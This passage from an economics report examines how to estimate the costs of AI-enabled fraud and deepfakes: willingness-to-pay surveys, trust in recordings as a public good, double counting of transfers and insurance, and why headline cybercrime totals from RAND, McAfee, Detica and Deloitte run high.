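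Wheeler's criticism of the surveys' precision is better supported. The 2003 report's confidence interval for a burglary, $17,500 to $29,000, covers only sampling error. Lee and Fisher's results varied about fivefold depending on the treatment of outliers and the size of the risk reduction. For fraud, though, survey values do not always exceed other estimates. Lee and Fisher's range for consumer fraud is $255 to $1,229, and a later study by Cohen put it at $1,200. Both are well below the Home Office's £2,884 for an average fraud, although the definitions differ.

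Comparing payments within one survey avoids relying on the dollar values. Using the same data as Lee and Fisher, Galvin, Loughran and colleagues ranked what the public would rather fund in *Victim Compensation Policy and White-Collar Crime*. The ranking holds if most respondents exaggerate what they would pay by a similar factor. A regulator could learn from such a survey whether the public would pay more to reduce voice-clone fraud or sexual deepfakes, and by roughly what ratio, but would still need a dollar figure from elsewhere to compare with the cost of a rule.

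### Loss of trust as a public good

When people stop believing recordings, there is no list of victims or incidents to count. A journalist may spend longer checking a genuine video, a court may doubt an authentic confession, and a politician caught on tape can say the tape is fake. Trust in recordings is close to what economists call a *public good*, because one person's reliance on it leaves just as much for others and it is hard to exclude people who don't pay. Contingent valuation suits goods like this. According to Lee and Fisher, its foundations include work after the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, when economists tried to value damage to a coast that many Americans would never visit.

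A survey on trust would first have to describe it in terms people can picture. *Paying AI to Detect AI* (Fu and Hanaki, 2025) cites a review of 56 studies in which people judged deepfakes correctly about 56% of the time, little better than chance. Interviewers could describe a public system for marking genuine recordings that would raise this to 90%, then ask whether the household would vote for it if it added a given amount to every phone bill. The amount should vary between respondents. Some should also be offered a smaller improvement, say to 70%, so that analysts can check whether willingness to pay rises with the benefit.

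The calculation is simpler than for crimes because it involves no division. If 25 million households would pay £6 a year on average, the improvement is worth £150 million a year. The interviewer would need to ask separately what people would pay for protection from scams, because people who vote for trustworthy recordings will probably also be thinking of their bank accounts.

Asking individuals what they would pay for their own protection would not give the same answer as asking what they would pay to protect everyone, because the value of trust depends on what everyone else does. An experiment on social media shows how to measure this dependence. *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2025) measured how much American college students value TikTok and Instagram. The experimenters asked active users for the smallest payment they would accept to deactivate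 an account for four weeks while everyone else stayed on. They would later draw an offer at random and pay it only to students whose answers showed they would accept it, which gave students a reason to answer honestly. They then asked the same question, this time supposing that the other participants at the university had also received offers to deactivate. Finally, students could pay, or ask for payment, to have all participating students' accounts deactivated, including their own.

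| Average active user, four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves alone | Needs $55 | Needs $47 |
| Leaves when others have offers to leave | Needs $39 | Needs $37 |
| Everyone leaves | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

The first row is the usual measure of what a product is worth, and it makes both platforms look valuable. The last one reverses the sign. In the model of Bursztyn and colleagues, the difference between the two measures is the effect of other people's use on someone who stays out:

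$$\text{effect on a non-user} = \text{value of the platform's existence} - \text{value of own access}$$

An average TikTok user who left while everyone else stayed would be $79 worse off (−$24 − $55) over the four weeks than if nobody around them had the app. For Instagram the loss is $53. Students who stayed on platforms they wished didn't exist most often said they did so for fear of missing out. According to *Product market traps in social media* (2026), the team's policy brief, 83% of non-users in the TikTok experiment would also pay something for everyone to leave.

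Bursztyn and colleagues used the same design to study maps apps, whose use has little effect on other people. The value fell but stayed clearly positive, which suggests that students were not simply expressing dislike of technology companies.

Only 57% of students who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey agreed to take part in the deactivation experiment, so the participants may differ from other students. The team promised a mass deactivation only if it could recruit two-thirds of a university's students, and Instagram participants thought this had about a 45% chance of happening. Those who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the platform's existence, so participants' doubt probably led the experiment to underestimate the harm.

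A similar comparison could separate the private and collective value of trust in recordings. Suppose a badge could mark a phone call as coming from a verified person. If most callers had one, people would start to doubt those who didn't, and someone might pay £5 for a badge while wishing that badges had never become necessary. Total sales would count that £5 as a benefit. But a badge also reassures the person who answers, who pays nothing, so sales could instead understate its value. A survey could show which effect is larger by asking people what they would pay for their own badge, and then for everyone in their workplace to have one. A real-money version would have to stay within a small community, because experimenters cannot take deepfakes out of circulation the way they can switch off an app for four weeks.

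The loss of trust can also raise the value of sources that people still believe. Campante, Durante and colleagues, in *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, ran a field experiment with the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, in which some readers learned how hard it is to spot AI-generated images. These readers trusted news less, including the newspaper's own, but their daily visits to its site rose by 2.5% immediately afterwards. After five months the newspaper had kept 1.1% more of them as subscribers, equivalent to a fall of about a third in the cancellation rate. Choices like these could be used to estimate how much people value reliable information. The newspaper's extra income does not measure the harm, though, because readers may have been defending themselves against misinformation or moving money from another publisher.

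### What people would pay for protection from AI misuse

Few studies have estimated what people would pay for protection from deepfakes or AI-enabled fraud. Opinion surveys mostly measure support. In Boston University's *Big margins support protections against AI-powered “deepfakes” on social media, survey finds* (2025), 84% of Americans agreed that the law or other safeguards should protect people from unauthorised use of their voice and likeness. The question gave no price, so a regulator cannot use the result to judge whether people value the protection at £1 a year or £100. A survey by iProov (2026) found that 74% of 2,000 people in Britain and the United States would switch banks for guaranteed protection against deepfake-enabled fraud. That question also gave no price, and iProov sells identity checks, so it profits from the result.

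Fu and Hanaki describe their study as one of the first economic experiments to measure willingness to pay (WTP) for detecting deepfakes. Participants in a laboratory estimated how much of a news article an AI model had written, and could pay for help from a detector based on ChatGPT or from another participant. They offered more for the detector, although it was no more helpful than human partners, and was less helpful for articles by the newer model, GPT-4o. Feedback on their performance did not correct this, and afterwards participants were more likely to raise their offers for the detector.

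Participants also offered no more when the articles were harder to judge. Payments for crime reduction were similarly flat, but those were hypothetical and these were real, so hypothetical payment cannot be the whole explanation. Offering no more may be partly sensible, since help is worth little on a task that the helper can't do either.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) is an experiment on the risk that personal data given to an AI service will leak. Participants could bid for a label that guaranteed no leak, and the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum, though people who chose the personalised service overpaid somewhat. Bids may have been closer to optimal than in Fu and Hanaki's study because the label removed the risk completely, so participants did not have to judge how well it worked.

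Neither experiment gives a value that a regulator could assign to a voice-clone scam or a sexual deepfake, because both involved small stakes in a laboratory. But they suggest that people price protection better when they know how large the risk is and how much of it the protection removes. For voice cloning, an interviewer can describe a programme and say how much of the risk it would remove, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for the size of the risk.

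## Transfers and double counting

The methods described so far overlap, because a household deciding what it would pay for fewer scams already considers the savings and sleep it might lose. Adding the results together would therefore count some losses more than once, as figures for an invented country illustrate. Fraudsters there carry out 50,000 cloned-voice scams a year and take £2,000 each time, or £100 million in all. The victims' time and distress are worth £50 million. Banks and phone companies spend £40 million a year on defences against these scams, and households spend another £20 million, including the value of their time. In a survey, the country's 5 million households say they would pay an average of £30 a year each for a programme that would halve the risk.

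Households offer a total of £150 million for a programme that would prevent 25,000 scams, or £6,000 per scam prevented. Applying that value to all 50,000 scams gives £300 million.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Money taken | £100 million |
| Victims' time and distress | £50 million |
| Defence | £60 million |
| Willingness to pay, extended to all scams | £300 million |
| Everything added together | £510 million |

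### Taking the £510 million apart

The survey figure already contains the households' own expected losses and precautions, as the last section explained, so the total counts the £100 million, the £50 million and the households' own £20 million twice. Removing the duplicates leaves £340 million, including £40 million spent by banks and phone companies. Customers ultimately pay for that spending too, through fees, but few people would think of bank fees when answering a question about scams. Interviewers can make sure respondents leave such fees out by telling them to assume that fees and taxes stay the same.

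Scams cost the average household £30 a year in money, time and distress, so halving them would save £15. If precautions also fell by half, the household would save another £2. The average household said in the survey that it would pay £30 to halve scams, so the remaining £13 must reflect fear, concern for other people and any exaggeration in the answers. We cannot tell from the survey alone how much of the £13 is exaggeration.

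Refunds would reduce the overlap. If banks repaid half of the stolen money, households would expect to lose less and would presumably offer less. An analyst who counts stolen money as a cost could then add the refunded £50 million to the survey figure, because the banks bear that loss and the households left it out of their answers.

Extending the estimate to all scams is doubtful for a different reason. Households valued only a fall in their yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%, not the removal of the remaining 0.5%. They might pay less for that second reduction because they would already feel fairly safe, or more because only the end of cloned-voice scams would let them trust a familiar voice again. Cohen (2000) notes a similar limit in *Measuring the Costs and Benefits of Crime and Justice*: values derived from house prices hold only for small changes around the current crime rate.

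The £300 million estimate also depends on asking about a 50% cut, since people in such surveys tend to offer about the same amount for small and large reductions. If these households would have paid £30 to end the scams altogether, the estimate for all scams would be £150 million.

Several smaller totals are defensible, as long as the analyst states which question each one answers.

| Question | What to count | Yearly total |
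|---|---|---|
| What do victims lose? | Money taken, time and distress | £150 million |
| What do the scams cost everyone except the fraudsters? | The same, plus defence | £210 million |
| What do the scams use up or destroy? | Time, distress and defence | £110 million, plus the fraudsters' own effort |
| What is halving the risk worth to households? | Willingness to pay, as asked | £150 million |

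The two £150 million figures are equal only by coincidence. One is what victims lose to all 50,000 scams, and the other is the survey's value for preventing half of them. Suppose a rule would halve the scams at a cost of £100 million a year. The survey's £150 million exceeds that cost, but the £75 million that victims would no longer lose does not. Adding the two benefits to get £225 million would count the victims' losses twice.

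### Whether stolen money is a cost

The totals of £210 million and £110 million differ only by the £100 million that fraudsters took, and economists have argued for decades about whether to count such money. Demmert (1979), in *Crime and Crime Control*, compares selling a car, having it stolen, and having vandals wreck it. The owner is left without the car in all three cases, but only the vandals destroy it.

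Leaving stolen money out because it is a transfer treats thieves as members of society whose gains matter. Cohen reports that the economist Philip Cook, who would leave transfers out, acknowledged this assumption. William Trumbull rejected it, arguing that people who break the criminal law have no *standing*, meaning that analysts should ignore their gains and losses.

The dispute over whether to count offenders' gains goes back to a 1968 model by Gary Becker, which subtracts the offender's gain from the victim's loss. Miceli (2021), in *Should Offenders' Gains Be Counted*, traces the debate that followed. George Stigler objected that there was no evidence that society values a murderer's or arsonist's gain from the crime. David Friedman replied that if benefits to bad people never count, every rule against bad people will look efficient, and the analyst will have assumed the conclusion.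 Steven Shavell suggested a middle position, in which society gives little value to an offender's enjoyment of the victim's suffering but may count other gains, such as a speeding driver's gain from arriving on time.

Shavell's test would give no weight to the pleasure a man takes in humiliating a woman with a fake nude image. It does not settle whether to count the money a fraudster gets by cloning a voice, because the fraudster would be just as pleased if the victim never noticed the loss.

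Miceli favours counting offenders' gains, because the law determines who the offender is. When a farmer kills cattle that are trampling the crops, the farmer is the criminal if ranchers may let their cattle roam, but the rancher is the criminal if the law protects the crops. This point matters little for fraud, which nobody proposes to legalise, but much more for a new rule on AI. A ban on cloning voices without consent would also apply to a comedian who clones a politician's voice for a parody. Leaving the comedian's loss out of an impact assessment because the rule would make the comedian an offender assumes that the rule is right.

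Official British estimates count stolen money as a cost. Brand and Price distinguish transfers that both sides want, such as gambling, from theft, which the victim does not want and which moves property out of the legal economy. Cornwell and Watkins estimate that fraud against individuals and businesses costs £14.4 billion in total, including about £3.7 billion taken by fraudsters. Excluding the stolen money would cut the total by 26%.

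Cohen reaches the same practical result by arguing that analysts of crime policy should count external costs rather than social costs. A stolen £2,000 is an external cost whatever the thief does with it. Zimring and Hawkins objected that counting the full value of a stolen $50,000 Mercedes would justify spending $49,999 to prevent the theft. Cohen replies that this spending would still be wasteful if a $200 measure would also prevent the theft. Analysts therefore have to compare a rule with cheaper alternatives as well as with the harm it prevents.

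The dispute matters less to a national government when the fraudsters live abroad. The money they take is lost to the victims' country, even if a worldwide estimate would count it as a transfer.

### What thieves use up

Economists who exclude stolen money from the social cost of theft still have to count the resources thieves use up to get it. Fraudsters spend time, buy software and phone lines, and pay people to launder the proceeds. Becker argued that if anyone can enter the business of theft, more people will do so until an extra thief earns no more than the effort is worth. The total stolen then roughly equals the value of the resources thieves use up. Demmert adds that if entry is restricted, perhaps because a few gangs control the trade, the amount stolen is only an upper limit on the value of those resources.

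Suppose fraudsters in the invented country use up £70 million of labour and equipment to take the £100 million, and so are £30 million better off. An analyst who counts everyone equally subtracts that £30 million from the victims' loss and gets a cost of £70 million. An analyst who gives the fraudsters no standing ignores their gain and gets £100 million. If competition pushed the fraudsters' costs up to £100 million, both would get £100 million. Neither should add the £70 million to the £100 million, because the fraudsters cover those costs out of what they steal.

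The choice can decide whether a rule passes. The next table shows the yearly saving from a rule that halves the scams, assuming defence spending stays the same.

| Treatment of stolen money | Saving from halving the scams | Result if the rule costs £50 million |
|---|---|---|
| Count all of it | £75 million | Passes |
| Leave it out entirely | £25 million | Fails |
| Count only the fraudsters' effort | £60 million | Passes |

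AI probably widens the gap between the first and third rows, at least for a time. A fraudster who can run a hundred calls at once uses less labour for each pound stolen, so more of the takings are profit until others enter the business. Wages are also a poor measure of effort where gangs force people to work in scam compounds. Those workers are victims too, and the total should include their loss of freedom, whatever they are paid.

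Willingness-to-pay surveys also include transfers, because households count the money they might lose as a loss. Of the £150 million that households offered, £50 million corresponds to thefts prevented. An analyst who excludes transfers elsewhere in the analysis would have to subtract that amount, leaving £100 million, and then add the £35 million worth of effort that fraudsters would no longer put in.

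### The effect on a national total

National estimates of the cost of crime depend heavily on whether they include transfers from victims to criminals. *The Aggregate Cost of Crime in the United States* (Anderson 2021) puts the yearly cost at $4.71 trillion to $5.76 trillion with transfers and $2.86 trillion to $3.92 trillion without them. The transfers come to about $1.85 trillion, which is over a third of the lower estimate that includes them and more than the width of either range (roughly $1.05 trillion). A total reported without saying whether it includes transfers is therefore hard to interpret.

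His earlier estimates, both excluding transfers, were just over $1 trillion in *The Aggregate Burden of Crime* (1999) and $1.7 trillion in the 2012 book discussed in the section on defence. Prices rose and he added categories that earlier studies had left out, so the increase does not show that crime has become worse.

*Incidence and Costs of Personal and Property Crimes in the USA, 2017* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2021) gives a total of $2.6 trillion, with $620 billion in monetary costs and the rest in lost quality of life. That is close to Anderson's lower figure without transfers, but Miller and colleagues multiply the number of crimes by a cost for each one, while Anderson also includes spending and time that no particular crime caused, such as the time people spend locking doors. The similar totals therefore don't confirm each other, and adding them would count many of the same injuries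 twice. Cohen warns against adding up separate studies for this reason.

Anderson deals with the disagreement by listing each item separately, so that readers can remove transfers, psychological costs or the value of criminals' time. A reader who includes transfers should exclude the criminals' time, since it is part of what the thieves used up to get the money. Estimates of the cost of AI misuse would be easier to use if they also listed each item, with stolen money on its own line.

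### Overlaps typical of AI misuse

An analyst can count the same insured loss three times, as the victim's loss, the insurer's payout and the premiums that fund it. Brand and Price give the example of a household that pays a £150 premium to cover an average loss of £100. Across many households, £100 of each premium returns to victims. If the other £50 pays for the insurer's staff and offices, the cost per household is £150, made up of £100 of losses and £50 of administration. An analyst can count either the premium or these two parts, but not both.

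Cornwell and Watkins report that British businesses with employees spent about £5.8 billion in a year on insurance policies that covered fraud. Of this, they count only the £495 million they estimate insurers used for administration. Counting the full premiums would have raised their total from £14.4 billion to £19.7 billion. The premiums were more than eleven times the £507 million that businesses lost to fraudsters, so the policies probably covered many other risks.

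Ransoms raise the same problem. *Who Pays*, a paper from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026. The casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023. Suppose a company pays a £5 million ransom, its insurer repays £4 million, and restoring its systems costs £3 million. A survey of victims will record the £5 million, and the insurer's accounts will record the £4 million. Adding both to the repair costs gives £12 million, but the company and its insurer have lost only £8 million between them. An analyst who leaves out transfers would count only the £3 million in repairs and the value of the attackers' effort.

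A data breach often contributes to later fraud, because stolen personal details make a cloned voice more convincing. Suppose a retailer spends £6 million on investigating a breach and warning its customers, then pays £4 million to compensate customers who were later defrauded. The retailer reports a cost of £10 million, and fraud statistics record the customers' £4 million losses separately. Adding the two figures gives £14 million, but the combined cost is £10 million because the compensation only moves the customers' loss to the retailer. The simplest solution is to count stolen money under fraud and only the investigation and warnings under the breach.

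Lost sales are usually the most exaggerated item in a company's own account of its losses. Suppose an AI-assisted attack closes an online shop for three days, and the shop loses £2 million of sales. The goods would have cost £1.4 million to buy and deliver, so the shop loses £0.6 million of profit. If customers spend £1.5 million of the £2 million at rival shops with the same profit margin, the rivals gain £0.45 million. Society's loss of profit is about £0.15 million, plus the inconvenience to customers.

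Adding the fall in the company's share price would also be double counting, because the fall reflects investors' estimates of the lost profit and the repair bills. Cornwell and Watkins do include effects such as share value in their category for lost business output, but the whole category is only £0.3 billion.

Displaced crime can mislead in the same way. Anderson describes a town that hires more police and pushes some of its crime into the next town. The first town has less crime, but the total across both towns is unchanged, and the extra police still have to be paid for. A bank that stops cloned-voice calls could push fraudsters towards another bank's customers. An estimate based only on the first bank's records would then count a saving that the country has not made.

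Security budgets often include repairs after an attack, so the GovAI estimate added only half of the world's cybersecurity spending to its losses. An error in that share changes the total, because the repair costs had already been counted from a separate source. Cornwell and Watkins also assume an even split between prevention and response where banks could not separate them. Their assumption is much safer because both halves come from the banks' figures and both go into the total, so a wrong split only moves costs from one row to another.

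The Home Office figures may still count some defence spending twice. Cornwell and Watkins add £3.6 billion of defence spending from a survey of businesses to £970 million that banks say they spend on preventing fraud. They assume that the two do not overlap, because the banks' figure covers protecting customers and not the banks themselves. A bank answering the survey might not have made that distinction. Even if the survey had captured all £970 million, removing the overlap would lower the £14.4 billion total by only 7%.

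Cohen notes that American juries are supposed to compensate victims for their expenses as well as their suffering, so an analyst who adds a whole award to the victim's medical bills counts the bills twice. A jury-based figure for distress can replace a survey value but should not be added to it.

### Which components to combine

Analysts can build a total by starting from losses and adding response and defence costs, or by starting from households' willingness to pay and adding only the costs that households did not consider. The table applies to a yearly total. An estimate of a rule's benefits should include only the part of each component that the rule would change.

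| Component | Can be added to | Should not be added to |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from victims | Victims' time and distress, response costs, defence | Refunds, insurance payouts, offenders' effort, households' willingness to pay |
| Offenders' effort, where transfers are left out | Victims' time and distress, response costs, defence | Money taken from victims |
| Victims' time and distress | Money taken, response costs, defence | Jury awards for the same harm, households' willingness to pay |
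| Response and repair costs | Money taken, victims' distress, defence without repairs | Insurance payouts for the same repairs, security budgets that include them |
| Insurance administration | Losses, response costs, defence | Premiums |
| Households' own precautions | Losses, response costs, companies' defence | Households' willingness to pay |
| Banks' and companies' defence | Losses, response costs, households' willingness to pay if they assumed that fees would not change | Fees that customers pay to cover it |
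| Police and courts | Losses, defence, households' willingness to pay if they assumed that taxes would not change | Taxes that pay for them |
| Profit on lost sales that no rival gained | Response costs, defence | Fall in the company's share price |
| Households' willingness to pay | Costs to companies and government that households did not consider | Households' own losses, distress and precautions |

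## Why headline totals run high

A total with no overlaps can still be off by a factor of ten if one of its inputs is wrong. Max Singer, a policy researcher, gave the classic example in a 1971 essay on "mythical numbers". New York officials often said that the city's heroin addicts stole $2 billion to $5 billion in property a year. The reasoning was that 100,000 addicts spending $30 a day need $1.1 billion a year, and a thief gets only about a quarter of what an item is worth, so addicts must steal about $4.4 billion. Singer estimated how much property people in the city lost to theft and concluded that addicts could have stolen only about a tenth of the official figure.

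The economist Peter Reuter argued in 1984 that such numbers survive because many people have an interest in a high figure and almost nobody has an interest in accuracy.

Inflated figures can also distort the comparison of costs and benefits. In 1987 Edwin Zedlewski of the National Institute of Justice calculated that a year in prison cost $25,000 and saved society $430,000, because the average prisoner would otherwise commit 187 crimes at $2,300 each. Zimring and Hawkins, whose Mercedes argument appears in the last section, replied that if this were true, the recent growth of American prisons should already have ended almost all crime. A few very active offenders had raised the average to 187, and the $2,300 average included spending on security guards and locks, most of which would continue if one more person went to prison.

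### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Surveys can also overstate total losses. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*, Florêncio and Herley (2011) consider a survey of 1,000 people that represents 200 million adults. Every dollar a respondent reports adds $200,000 to the national total, so one person who claims to have lost $50,000 adds $10 billion.

Understated losses don't cancel out overstated ones, because a reported loss can't be below zero. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 respondents actually lost $500 each.

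| What the victims report | Sum of answers | National estimate |
|---|---|---|
| All 20 tell the truth | $10,000 | $2.0 billion |
| One says she lost nothing | $9,500 | $1.9 billion |
| One says $50,000 instead of $500 | $59,500 | $11.9 billion |
| One says $50,000 and the other 19 say nothing | $50,000 | $10.0 billion |

Even if every other victim forgot the crime entirely, the estimate would still be five times too high.

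Florêncio and Herley, who worked at Microsoft's research laboratory, describe surveys in which one or two answers greatly changed the estimate. In a 1983 survey by the US Federal Reserve, one wrongly recorded answer raised the estimate of American household wealth by $1 trillion, or 10%. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission surveyed 4,917 people about identity theft and discarded two answers as irrelevant or implausible. Keeping them would have raised the estimate from $15.6 billion to about $53 billion. The commission's estimates for 2004 and 2008 were $47 billion and $54 billion, so identity theft appears to have fallen sharply in 2006 and then recovered, but the estimates would have changed little over the period if the two answers had been kept.

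False reports inflate survey estimates more when the crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and another 1% falsely say they are, half of the reported victims may be invented, and a larger sample won't correct this. Victims may also be more willing than other people to answer a survey about crime. If they are five times as likely to respond, the estimated victimisation rate for a rare crime will be about five times too high.

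Florêncio and Herley's conclusion that nobody should put any faith in the cybercrime surveys they examined seems too sweeping, because false answers cause the upward bias, while honest answers in a small sample usually give an estimate that is too low. Suppose one adult in 10,000 loses $1 million and nobody else loses anything, so the average loss is $100. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 90% chance of finding no victims and estimating the average at zero, and about a 10% chance of finding at least one and estimating it at $1,000 or more. Surveys that find a victim are probably the ones that make headlines.

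The GovAI estimate for individuals has the same weakness, although it rests on 10,000 respondents. After scaling, each dollar a respondent reported adds about $420,000 to the world total. One false answer of $100,000 would therefore add $42 billion to an estimate of about $200 billion.

### Pricing what could be lost

Some totals are high because they count the value of what criminals could take or destroy, and readers mistake this for actual losses. The best-known case is a 2018 study by the research organisation RAND, whose estimates run from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion, or 1.1% to 32.4% of world GDP, according to the summary reproduced in Schneier's *Estimating the Cost of Internet Insecurity* (2018). Lukosiute and colleagues explain how RAND's three models work.

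| Model | What it prices | Direct cost | Cost including knock-on effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assets and income that about 50 Dutch companies considered vulnerable, scaled up | $275 billion | $799 billion |
| 2 | All assets and income, whether or not hackers could affect them | $3.2 trillion | $10.1 trillion |
| 3 | Share of revenue lost in about 900 recorded incidents, applied to whole industries | $6.6 trillion | $22.5 trillion |

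Models 1 and 2 leave out the probability of an attack. Fire could destroy £200 million of property in a town of 1,000 houses worth £200,000 each, but if one house burns down every two years, the yearly loss is £100,000. Model 2 also counts things that hackers can't harm, such as the cornfield in RAND's example.

Model 3 starts from real losses, but they come from incidents serious enough for Advisen, a company that collects data for insurers, to record. The model then assumes that every business in an industry loses the same share of its revenue as the one that was attacked.

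RAND meant the study to provide a method rather than a measurement. It came with a spreadsheet, Dreyer (2018), *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk Calculator*, in which users can change the assumptions, and it reported a wide range of results partly to show how much those assumptions matter. Lukosiute and colleagues treat the results as theoretical maximums. However, RAND's summary calls them "the global cost of cyber crime", which helps explain why people quote them as losses.

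An earlier RAND study by Romanosky, *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016), gives a very different impression. It examined 12,000 incidents from Advisen's data.

### Totals without a calculation

In January 2009 the antivirus company McAfee announced that companies worldwide had lost more than $1 trillion the year before. Maass and Rajagopalan (2012), two journalists at ProPublica, found that the number appeared in the press release but not in the study it announced. McAfee had surveyed about 1,000 executives, whose companies lost an average of $4.6 million in intellectual property. A McAfee spokesman said staff multiplied the average loss by the number of similar companies. A total of $1 trillion implies about 217,000 such companies.

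Researchers at Purdue University analysed the survey for McAfee. One of them, Rees Ulmer, told the journalists that she had almost certainly warned the company that the survey could not support the figure, though McAfee denied receiving a warning. Ross Anderson, who contributed to the study, said he would have objected if he had known about the figure. President Obama used it in a speech four months after McAfee published it.

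McAfee later paid for a new study by CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2013 the study put American losses from cybercrime at $20 billion to $140 billion a year, according to The Verge's *Cybercrime said to cost US $140 billion, radically less than previous estimates*. Even the top of that range, scaled up to the world economy, is well under $1 trillion.

Maass and Rajagopalan also tried to trace a claim that intellectual property theft costs American companies $250 billion a year. The head of the National Security Agency attributed the figure to the security company Symantec. Symantec had cited a legal paper that didn't contain the number, and the source it meant to cite relied on a 2003 speech by the FBI's director. The FBI said it had not produced the figure and pointed to a government document that cited the US Trade Representative. That office pointed to a Chamber of Commerce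 paper, which cited the FBI.

Detica, a consultancy that sold cyber security services, put the cost of cyber crime to Britain at £27 billion a year in *The Cost of Cyber Crime*, which the British government published in 2011. The total included £9.2 billion for stolen intellectual property and £7.6 billion for industrial espionage, but Detica had no count of thefts. For intellectual property, it assessed how valuable each industry's secrets were and how easily thieves could get them, then assigned a probability of theft. Detica described its method but did not publish these probabilities, although 60% of the total depends on such judgements, as Light Blue Touchpaper's *Why the Cabinet Office's £27bn cyber crime cost estimate is meaningless* (2011) points out. For espionage, it estimated what criminals could gain from secrets such as merger plans, which Straight Statistics' *More eye-watering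 figures for cybercrime* describes as "measuring motive, not crime".

Detica warned on page 5 of its report that its results were an illustrative guide and not robust estimates, but the summary says the real cost is probably much greater. Information Age's *Cost of cyber crime is not science fiction, says Detica* reports that Detica's technical director defended the figure as a "first effort" and argued that nobody should claim there is an economic problem without quantifying it.

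A figure with a weak basis can still be roughly right. Research commissioned by the UK government (2025) puts the cost of cyberattacks aimed at intellectual property at £1 billion to £8.5 billion in 2024. Detica's £9.2 billion is not far above that range, though adjusting for inflation would widen the gap. The same research puts the cost of significant cyberattacks on British businesses at £14.7 billion a year, using an average of almost £195,000 per attack, about 24 times the £8,260 average in DSIT's survey. The averages differ partly because the research covers only significant attacks. The researchers also used a KPMG database of about 1,500 costs, which probably over-represents expensive attacks and may explain another part of the difference.

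The largest totals in circulation have no published calculation. Cybersecurity Ventures, a research and publishing company, projected that cybercrime would cost the world $6 trillion a year by 2021, and the security company eSentire put the figure at $9.5 trillion for 2024. The blog post *Say $6 Trillion Again ... I DARE you* (CyberCrime & Doing Time, 2021) traces the $6 trillion and an earlier figure of $3 trillion to a scenario by the World Economic Forum and the consultancy McKinsey. The scenario concerned economic value that the world might fail to create over six years if cyberattacks led to heavier regulation. This hypothetical six-year loss became an actual annual loss, which then doubled. The forum later repeated the $6 trillion figure, citing Cybersecurity Ventures.

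### Deloitte's $40 billion

The most widely quoted forecast for AI-enabled fraud comes from the accounting and consulting firm Deloitte, which wrote in 2024 that generative AI could raise American fraud losses from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion by 2027.

Deloitte started from the 26 types of fraud in the FBI's complaint records. Its staff scored each type by how much generative AI might increase the risk, then chose growth rates for three scenarios. The forecast is therefore a set of expert judgements applied to complaint data. Deloitte does not publish the scores or the growth rates for each type. Its overall growth rate of 32% a year gives about $37 billion, not the $40 billion it forecast.

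The $40 billion is the highest of the three scenarios. The middle one reaches $30 billion, according to The Daily Hodl (2024), and the lowest about $22 billion, according to Biometric Update. The starting figure of $12.3 billion covers fraud in general, not just AI fraud. It is close to the $12.5 billion that victims reported to the FBI in 2023 for internet crime of every kind, and a Deloitte principal described it to Equipment Finance News as fraud losses in the United States. But the Deloitte edition for Korean readers calls it losses from AI-based fraud.

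Other publishers have changed the forecast's meaning further. Quartz reported it as losses for American banks. ScamVerify, which sells scam detection, cites two other companies for its claim that AI-enabled fraud cost the world $12.5 billion in 2025 and will cost $40 billion by 2027.

Comparing the forecast with the FBI's records gives a mixed result. The table assumes steady growth towards each of the two higher scenarios.

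| Year | On course for $30 billion | On course for $40 billion | Losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion |
| 2024 | $15.4 billion | $16.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
| 2025 | $19.2 billion | $22.2 billion | $20.9 billion |
| 2027 | $30.0 billion | $40.0 billion | |

Total losses have grown about as fast as Deloitte expected, but the records contain little evidence that AI was the reason. AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million in 2025. Even if AI-related losses had been zero two years earlier, they would explain only about a tenth of the $8.4 billion increase. The AI label is unreliable, so the true share could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger for AI to be the main cause.

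The forecast does worse on business email compromise, which Deloitte singled out as especially vulnerable to AI. In its highest scenario, generative AI email fraud costs $11.5 billion in 2027. Reported losses from all business email compromise rose from $2.7 billion in 2022 to about $3 billion in 2025, and would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach that figure. Total reported losses have kept pace with the forecast because of other crimes, mainly investment fraud.

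Deloitte advises banks on preventing fraud and recommends that they spend more on it. That is a reason to check the forecast, but it does not mean the forecast is wrong.

### Why totals can also run low

Official figures often run too low, because most victims never report and most tallies leave out distress. Detica's total was probably too high for stolen secrets, but it excluded crimes without a financial motive, such as cyberbullying, and what people and firms spend on defence.

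Analysts can also go wrong by assuming that businesses that don't answer a survey lost nothing. In a 2005 survey by the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 77% of the 36,000 businesses did not respond. An analyst at NIST, the American standards agency, made a low estimate by assuming that none of these businesses had lost anything. If they instead lost as much on average as the firms that responded, the total for all industries would be close to $770 billion. The true total depends on whether firms with losses were more likely to respond, which we can't tell from the survey.

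Averages for a normal year also miss rare disasters. In 2022 a ransomware attack disrupted more than 20 Costa Rican government agencies for nearly two months and cost an estimated 2.4% of the country's GDP, according to the World Bank study *Cybersecurity Economics for Emerging Markets*. A survey of Costa Rican businesses the year before would not have detected that risk.

### Checks a reader can run

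Readers can test a headline total by dividing it by national output and by the number of adults. The next table does this with rounded figures for output and population.

| Claim | Amount | Share of GDP | Per adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's highest model, world | $22.5 trillion | 32% | $4,300 |
| eSentire, world, 2024 | $9.5 trillion | 9% | $1,600 |
| Detica, Britain, 2011 | £27 billion | 2% | £540 |
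| McAfee, world, 2008 | $1 trillion | 1.6% | $200 |
| GovAI, world | $500 billion | 0.5% | $90 |
| Deloitte, United States, 2027 | $40 billion | 0.1% | $150 |

For eSentire's figure to be right, costs would have to average $1,600 a year for every adult in the world, including the poorest. In the survey behind the GovAI estimate, American adults lost an average of $49 a year to six common crimes. Business losses and crimes the survey didn't cover could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it.

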